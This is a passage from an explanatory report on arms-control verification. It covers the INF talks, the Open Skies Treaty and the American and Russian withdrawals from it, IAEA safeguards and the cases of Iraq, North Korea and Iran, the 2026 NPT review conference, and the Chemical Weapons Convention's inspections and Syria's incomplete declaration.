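The missiles covered by the INF talks were small and their launchers could move at night, so neither side could rely on satellites to count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to missile sites. The Soviet Union refused. Its missile plants also made weapons that the treaty would not ban, and inspectors might have learned how many of these weapons there were and how they worked. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could learn in the United States about stealth technology,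 radar and industrial processes, and decided that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant. It devised a sensor for the plant's exit that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the plan would reveal enough, at a much lower risk to their own secrets.

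The Soviet leaders changed their minds for a different reason. They came to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that such visits would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. Other governments have also had weaknesses to hide. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The next year a British minister warned that inspection would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

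Coe and Vaynman use the INF talks to test their theory, arguing that a treaty followed once the trade-off became mild. The order of events fits, but other things had changed too. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 because American missiles had begun to arrive in Europe, and by 1987 Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. Better-designed inspections account for part of the change. The rest came from reduced Soviet fear of the United States, which inspection technology could not have produced.

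### How Open Skies works

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, does not limit weapons. Each member accepts observation flights over its entire territory, and a host may restrict or change a flight only for weather or safety reasons (Davis, 2021, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*).

Members keep the trade-off small by limiting what the aircraft can see. The cameras may not show details smaller than about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank. Specialists certify the aircraft and cameras in advance to make sure they stay within this limit. The treaty also permits infrared scanners and radar, but by the end of 2021 members were using only the cameras, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

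A visiting team submits its flight plan after it arrives. If the host proposes changes, the two sides must agree within eight hours of the original plan's submission, or the flight can be cancelled. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, the team normally has to finish within 96 hours of arriving. Officers from the host country sit in the aircraft, so the host knows what the visitors photographed, which it can't know when a satellite takes the pictures. Any other member can buy copies of the pictures.

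Members also divide the flights among themselves. Each has an active quota, the number of flights it may make, and a passive quota, the number it must accept. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna, the quotas depend on factors such as a country's area, population and military importance. The United States had an annual quota of 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus together, while no other member had more than 12. Members negotiate the distribution every autumn in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which decides by consensus.

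The treaty had 34 parties before the American withdrawal, and they had carried out more than 1,500 flights since 2002. Almost a third of the flights went over Russia and Belarus.

### Refused flights

Members began to limit one another's flights long before anyone left. Davis gives this order of events:

| Year | Restriction | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Russia bars flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia | Russia regards them as independent states, and the treaty forbids flights within 10 km of a non-member's border | Georgia bars Russian flights from 2012 |
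| 2014 | Russia limits flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km in total | A Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft | The United States and others call the limit a violation |
| 2017 | The United States limits the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ends overnight stays at two air bases | US complaints about Russian compliance | Russia reduces the number of airfields open to American aircraft |
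| 2019 | Russia refuses a Canadian–American flight over a military exercise | Flight safety | Russia offers another slot, by its own account, and the United States rejects it |

Open Skies could fail for lack of monitoring in a literal sense, because nothing is left of the treaty without the flights. New START's limits, by contrast, continued for almost three years after Russia suspended its part in that treaty. But the Open Skies disputes were not about secret cheating. Russia announced its restrictions on flights openly and gave legal reasons for them, and, as with New START's inspections, the other side knew at once when a host refused. Cameras could not settle the Georgian dispute, which was about whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia are states.

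Members also had no good way to punish a refusal. The obvious penalty was to refuse a flight in return, which left both sides seeing less. In 2018 the dispute between Russia and Georgia kept members from agreeing on quotas, so no regular quota flights took place that year.

### Why the United States left

On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty in six months but might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The Trump administration also said Moscow had "weaponized" the treaty by using it to target "critical infrastructure" in the United States and Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

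Photographing infrastructure broke no rule, because the treaty opens all of a member's territory to the cameras. The complaint was therefore about what the United States had agreed to reveal. The trade-off was real but probably mild, since Russia has its own reconnaissance satellites and American officers were on board the Russian flights. Aircraft do have some advantages, because satellites follow fixed orbits and can't photograph through cloud. European governments had more reason to worry than Washington did, because Moscow was more interested in watching Europe than in watching the United States (Daily Sabah, 2020), yet European allies wanted to keep the treaty. In October 2020 the members agreed on quotas that moved Russia's flights over the United States to Europe.

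Some critics called the treaty outdated because military and commercial satellites often take pictures as good as those from its aircraft, or better. This criticism was fair for the United States, whose satellites could see more than a camera limited to 30-centimetre resolution, but not for most of its allies. According to The Moscow Times (2021), two researchers in Hamburg warned that the American exit would be an important loss for NATO's European members because most had no reconnaissance satellites. The United States could leave without losing much intelligence, but its allies lost American flights, expertise and money for the treaty's commission.

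The United States gave Russian violations as its official reason for leaving the treaty. Twelve European governments shared its concerns about Russian conduct but regretted its decision, and no other member suggested that the violations were serious enough to endanger the treaty. In February 2020 Russia had allowed a flight of 505 km over Kaliningrad, the first to exceed the limit since 2014. The administration still gave notice in May, ignoring conditions that Congress had set for a withdrawal. By acting then, it ensured that the exit would take effect on 22 November, whoever won that month's presidential election. The administration seems more likely to have wanted to leave the treaty than to have been using the threat of leaving to restore compliance.

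The violations still discouraged the United States from rejoining the treaty. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the withdrawal, but in March 2021 his State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia continued to violate would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would normally also have required a two-thirds Senate vote, which Biden was unlikely to get.

### Why Russia followed

In November 2020 Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, demanded that the treaty's remaining members promise in writing not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States and to let Russia fly over American bases on their territory. Russia later gave them until 1 January 2021 to accept in a legally binding form. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, and on 15 January Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw.

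Secrecy can't be the whole reason Russia withdrew from the treaty. President Putin said that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and hand everything to the Americans, but for 18 years the treaty had let the United States photograph Russia from its own aircraft, and Russian officials said in early 2021 that they might reconsider if Washington returned. They were evidently willing to let the Americans see Russia as long as Russia could fly over the United States in return.

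Before the United States left the treaty, sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers argued that its exit would favour Russia, which could still watch American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. If they were right, Russia had a good reason to stay. Perhaps Moscow left because it cared more about equal treatment than about the pictures. It had also already stopped making flights and had imposed quarantine rules that made timely foreign flights over Russia practically impossible, so it may have valued the flights less than it claimed.

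The Biden administration told Russia on 27 May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice in June, and its exit took effect on 18 December. By then Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, and the remaining members no longer had a right to fly over them. But Russia had announced in January that it intended to leave, so the build-up is unlikely to have been the original reason.

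In a short essay, *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is a real technical problem, but argues that both sides first have to be open to a deal. Open Skies fits his argument, since its members had solved much of the technical problem in 1992, when Washington and Moscow both wanted an agreement.

### The flights that continue

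The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining parties, including Belarus and Ukraine, which still meet and carry out observation flights. According to a German government report published by the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025 and lent its specially equipped Airbus to allies. In 2026 Bosnia's defence ministry announced a Canadian and German flight over the country from 31 August, according to Mondo's *Njemački „erbas“ od ponedjeljka nad BiH*, and a Romanian one for the following week, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026).

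After Russia left the treaty, Graef expected Western members to fly over Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia instead, because NATO countries did not fly over one another. But in 2025, seven of the twelve flights involving Germany were by NATO members over other NATO members, and some of these were probably for training. Two went over Georgia, two went over Bosnia, and one was a Bosnian flight over Germany and its neighbours. None went over Belarus, which had depended on Russian aircraft and equipment.

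## Declared and undeclared nuclear sites: the NPT and IAEA safeguards

Members of the NPT leave inspection to the IAEA, an international agency, whereas the countries that still belong to Open Skies photograph one another's territory themselves. The NPT is much larger, with 191 parties according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Only North Korea has ever withdrawn, according to the CSIS essay *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

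### An unequal bargain

The NPT let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. They promised to work towards disarmament and to help other members with peaceful nuclear technology. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of them criticised the treaty as unfair from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

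Safeguards are just as unequal. Members without nuclear weapons accept them on all their nuclear material, while the five weapon states choose which plants to open and can withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found nothing wrong in these eight countries that year, but the finding covers only what they had placed under safeguards.

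### Following the material

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5 per cent for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically. A state can design a bomb in an ordinary office, so the IAEA mainly tracks the material.

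Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the main steps of IAEA safeguards. A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit, measure some of the material and compare the results with the state's accounts. They also check that each plant's layout matches its declared design, since an extra pipe could divert material. Between visits, cameras record activity, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If the cameras and seals work without a break, the IAEA has *continuity of knowledge* and doesn't have to measure everything again each time.

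The IAEA plans these checks around a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a state to make a bomb. It also sets *timeliness goals* for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
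| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the IAEA's significant quantities allow for losses in manufacturing and are not the minimum needed for an explosion. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

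The timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants and has made and tested the non-nuclear components. This is sensible because a state that prepares first and diverts material last would leave the least time to respond. The goals serve the same purpose as the words "in time" in the American standard of adequate verification.

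### How many cans to check

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take samples. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg. The IAEA's standard approximation for the number of cans to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

In the sampling formula n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)), n is the number of cans inspectors check, N is the total number of cans, d is the number the state must empty, and β is the risk, which the IAEA chooses, of missing all of the empty ones. If N is 200 and d is 4, a 90 per cent chance of detection (β = 0.1) requires checking 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 88 cans. A 50 per cent chance requires checking 32.

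If each can held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 cans for the same 90 per cent chance of finding it. A few large thefts are therefore harder to catch by sampling than many small ones, as was also the case with overloaded missiles under New START.

A cheater could also take 40 g from every can, a shortfall of 2 per cent that a quick radiation measurement might miss. The IAEA therefore combines quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few.

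Sampling works less well in plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, gas or powder. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. The IAEA could not detect the loss of 8 kg from the accounts alone, so at plants like this it relies heavily on cameras, seals and continuously running instruments.

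### Iraq

All of these methods test whether a state's declaration is *correct*, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is. They can't show that the declaration is *complete*, because inspectors could measure all 200 cans and still miss a store the state had left off the list.

Iraq exposed the weakness of inspecting only what a state declared. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was building an undeclared enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, it was installing calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and later abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone to build them again.

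The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader rights. That June, inspectors found trucks carrying the magnets away, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to much of the programme in July.

Iraq had also planned to cheat at a declared site. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it began a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to make a weapon before anyone could stop it. The war interrupted this work. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel, but perhaps only after several months.

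The IAEA could already ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and its ordinary inspections were unlikely to provide one. Baker lists pressures on those negotiating verification systems, including the protection of state and commercial secrets, the cost and disruption of inspections, and respect for sovereignty. A system limited to declared sites was much easier for governments to accept.

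### What the Additional Protocol adds

In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the model *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards agreement. A state that does so must tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors also get *complementary access* to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which can remain after a state has removed the equipment.

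Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors generally need a question to resolve before they can visit an undeclared place, and the host state may cover equipment or restrict their route to protect secrets. The protocol still makes a hidden programme harder to run, because the state has to hide the supply chain as well as the plant. The IAEA also combines its own findings with satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies.

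If the IAEA concludes under the protocol that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may ease ordinary inspections by accepting longer detection times at declared sites, because the state appears to have no secret plant that could use material diverted from them.

Baker finds that ordinary safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although the related weapon programmes were abandoned or discovered before they produced a bomb. He reports no known major failure of safeguards that include the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because nobody would know about a programme that stayed hidden. The protocol is also voluntary, so the states with the most to hide can refuse it or stop applying it, as Iran did.

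### North Korea

The IAEA's experience in Iraq soon helped it in North Korea, which had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. North Korea then declared that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon to collect samples for laboratory analysis. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so analysts could estimate when workers had separated it, and the samples pointed to several operations over several years. American satellite pictures also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

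In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

The IAEA had found the discrepancy within months of starting inspections, by checking the country's declaration against physical evidence. It could not establish how much plutonium the country had, but it knew that the declaration was wrong. The response was the weak part, because the IAEA "does not have the authority to take action directly" (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It can only report to its members and to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

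In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but negotiated the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, it was to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and heavy fuel oil until they were ready. The inspections needed to settle the original discrepancy would wait until construction was well advanced.

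The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, but the deal left the discrepancy unresolved, the reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium. In October 2002 the United States confronted it about enrichment and soon stopped the oil deliveries. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used the rest of the treaty's three-month notice period in 1993.

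The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions before North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. By then the outside world had known about the false declaration for 14 years. Better detection might have exposed the enrichment work sooner, but it would not have prompted a response. An attack risked a war that could devastate South Korea, and China did not want North Korea to collapse.

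### Iran and the 2015 deal

North Korea cheated, and other governments could not make it stop. Monitoring showed that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal, but the deal still collapsed.

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran. The IAEA then investigated and found violations, and its board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. After years of UN sanctions, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions.

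The deal's inspections went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that made the main centrifuge parts. This made a hidden enrichment plant much harder to build, since Iran would also have needed a hidden factory to make the centrifuges. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the work under the deal and the protocol would cost about €10.4 million a year, a very small sum for such an agreement.

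The IAEA verified Iran's implementation of the nuclear deal from January 2016. President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying with its limits. According to Wasil and colleagues, the administration argued that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and didn't cover ballistic missiles or Iran's role in regional conflicts. Some critics also feared that Iran could hide nuclear work despite the closer monitoring.

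These critics were partly right about the completeness of Iran's declarations. From 2019 the IAEA investigated uranium traces at places that Iran had never declared. But the evidence mostly concerned work from the early 2000s and did not show that Iran was breaking the deal's limits in 2018. The main American objections were to the deal's terms, so more inspection could not have resolved them.

Iran kept to the limits for another year while the United States restored its sanctions. It gradually began to exceed them from May 2019, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out any of its nuclear commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's remaining cameras and other equipment installed for the deal. Ordinary safeguards continued, so inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants. The IAEA's 2025 report shows that its knowledge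 of Iran's nuclear programme had become uneven by the June 2025 strikes.

| What the IAEA checked | Last checked |
|---|---|
| Pilot enrichment plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| Underground enrichment plant at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuels | 17 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Activities under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |

Inspectors could therefore follow Iran's declared uranium closely while losing track of the machines that could enrich it elsewhere. The IAEA reports that it can't restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made while inspectors were away. Even if they returned with full access, they would have to estimate what happened during that time.

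### Strikes, sanctions and lost access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had not cooperated fully over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. An attack on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the board's finding is unlikely to have caused it. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

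The IAEA replied that Iran could not lawfully suspend its safeguards agreement, much as Washington had rejected Russia's suspension of New START. Neither legal objection got inspectors back in.

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and interrupted the IAEA's count of the country's uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. The stock would need relatively little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The IAEA can no longer tell how much of the stock remains or where it is.

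UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany used the *snapback* provision of the 2015 nuclear deal in August. If a party to the deal formally complained that Iran was breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran as they could in an ordinary sanctions vote.

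Snapback solved part of the problem that Iklé described in 1961 by making a response almost automatic, but it did not bring compliance. On 9 September, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. It declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's safeguards and uranium stockpile. By then Iran had lost much of what a penalty could take away, since American sanctions had been in force for years and its main plants were in ruins.

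The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi attended the latest indirect talks between Washington and Tehran. In September the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 members in favour, 8 abstaining, and Russia, China and Niger against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto a resolution. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions, and politics among the major powers explains the difference much better than the quality of the evidence does.

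The IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the quarter before its November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical obstacle prevented access to the damaged sites. Iran had said in September that safe access was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Its president also said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. By November Iran was telling the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material since June* (2026).

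Iran may be refusing inspections because it is hiding uranium. It may also fear that inspectors' reports would show its enemies what had survived and where to strike next. As with Saddam Hussein's palaces, the refusal alone doesn't reveal the motive. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

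The IAEA now watches the sites through commercial satellite images, which leave large gaps. In early 2026 the images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Iran had told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the attack prevented the visit, and a year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

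### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review how well it is working. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one.

The dispute over Iran was a major reason the 2026 NPT Review Conference failed. The final draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, did not put the draft to the members. He called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

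The drafters had already removed much of what might have divided the members. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists the deletions, which included concerns about North Korea's weapons, a reference to Iran's non-compliance, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The failure didn't change anyone's obligations, because the treaty and the safeguards agreements remain in force whether or not a review conference agrees on a text. The political damage is harder to measure, but three failed conferences have made it more difficult for members to use these meetings to pressure a violator or the weapon states.

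### Why the treaty has lasted

In 1995 the NPT reached the end of its initial 25-year term. Its members could have let it end or extended it for a limited period, but they made it permanent. Unlike New START, it no longer has an end date.

The CSIS essay gives two reasons the treaty may restrain its members. It helps them learn about one another's capabilities and intentions, which makes cheating riskier, and it influences politics within each country. Inspection contributes to the first effect. If Japan and South Korea can see that each other's plants produce only fuel, neither needs a bomb to protect itself from the other.

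Most members also never had much reason to build a bomb. Many had no nuclear industry, and some of those that did, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection. In terms of the toy case, their gain from cheating was small, so even imperfect detection was enough to deter them. This helps explain why the treaty survived before 1991 with safeguards that could miss a programme as large as Iraq's.

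The number of members also affects whether a treaty survives. When Russia broke the INF Treaty, only the United States had to decide whether to leave, and it left. When North Korea left the NPT, Japan and South Korea had a reason to reconsider their own promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, but they kept American protection and would have faced American opposition if they had sought them. The other members had little to gain by leaving in response.

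According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea may be an exception, since American intelligence suspected in the 1990s that it already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

Comparing NPT members with non-members may overstate the treaty's effect, because states that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each one was to accept international commitments, then controlled for that willingness and for other influences on the decision to seek a bomb. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in several versions of the analysis, which suggests that the treaty did more than attract states that were already cooperative.

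Their method deals with the most obvious objection, but a government that readily joins treaties on other subjects, such as trade and the environment, may still want nuclear weapons because it fears a neighbour. The statistics also rest on a small number of cases. Fewer than about twenty countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, and since the 1990s there have been hardly any non-members to compare with. Earlier studies had reached mixed results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which raises the possibility that statistics can't answer the question at all.

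Fuhrmann and Lupu's result makes it more likely that the NPT as a whole has restrained its members. It can't show how much of that restraint comes from inspection, because members without nuclear weapons both promise not to build them and accept safeguards.

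## Proving a violation and responding to it: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC requires every member to declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has, whereas the NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that CWC members comply. Wasil and colleagues note that its founders modelled it on the IAEA.

Investigators working under the convention have repeatedly proved that someone used poison gas and have then had to establish who did it, a step called *attribution*. This problem hardly arose in the treaties between Washington and Moscow, because a missile silo in Siberia could only be Soviet.

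### How the OPCW checks

Each member declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors then visit and compare what they find with the declaration. While a country was destroying its weapons, inspectors stayed at the working destruction plants around the clock.

Civilian industry is harder to check because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. The convention therefore groups chemicals into three schedules by how much peaceful use they have. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

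| Group | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and their closest ingredients, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard agent | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | 10 |
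| Other plants | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals, some of which could switch to weapons | Many ordinary chemical works | 130 |

The last group contains roughly 4,000 plants, so at this rate inspectors would visit an average plant about once in thirty years. These visits may discourage a government from misusing a declared plant, but they can't reveal a plant the government has left off its list.

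Some violations also involve no suspicious plant. Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules because waterworks and factories widely use it. But the convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with its toxicity. An inspector who finds a tank of chlorine may therefore have no evidence of a violation until someone uses it in an attack.

The convention lets a member request a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. The suspected state has no right to refuse, but it can cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

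No member is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so the convention's strongest inspection power has never been tested on a real suspect. Governments have good reasons for caution. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to be confident about the location, and naming the location may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the weapons have been moved, the suspect can claim to be innocent.

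### Destroying the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023 workers at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile. It was also the last in any member's declared stockpile. The OPCW (2023) announced that inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

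The destruction of the American and Russian stockpiles is the convention's main success. Inspection was essential to it, because neither country would have taken the other's word that it had destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. But the convention was not the only cause, since Congress ordered the army in 1985, twelve years before the convention took effect, to destroy most of the American stock.

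Russia and the United States also missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Everyone could see the delay, but the other members had little reason to punish a country that was clearly getting rid of its weapons, so they let both continue under closer reporting.

Some older chemical weapons remain in China, where Japan left them during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far. Nobody disputes that Japan left them there or that it is working to destroy them, so the delay is mostly due to the difficulty of digging them up safely.

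### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the convention. It did so that September, under Russian and American pressure and to avert American airstrikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Syria's disarmament went well at first. Ships carried its declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, during its civil war, and other members of the convention destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

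Syria's declaration was incomplete, as Iraq's had been for its nuclear programme. An OPCW team began checking Syria's declaration in 2014 and raised 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Unlike in Iraq, the inspectors knew that the declaration was unreliable, and they reported this for years.

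The attacks continued too. From 2014 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission interviewed witnesses and analysed samples to determine whether attackers had used toxic chemicals. It had no mandate to identify the attackers, so in 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to do that. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the Mechanism's mandate, and it closed in November 2017.

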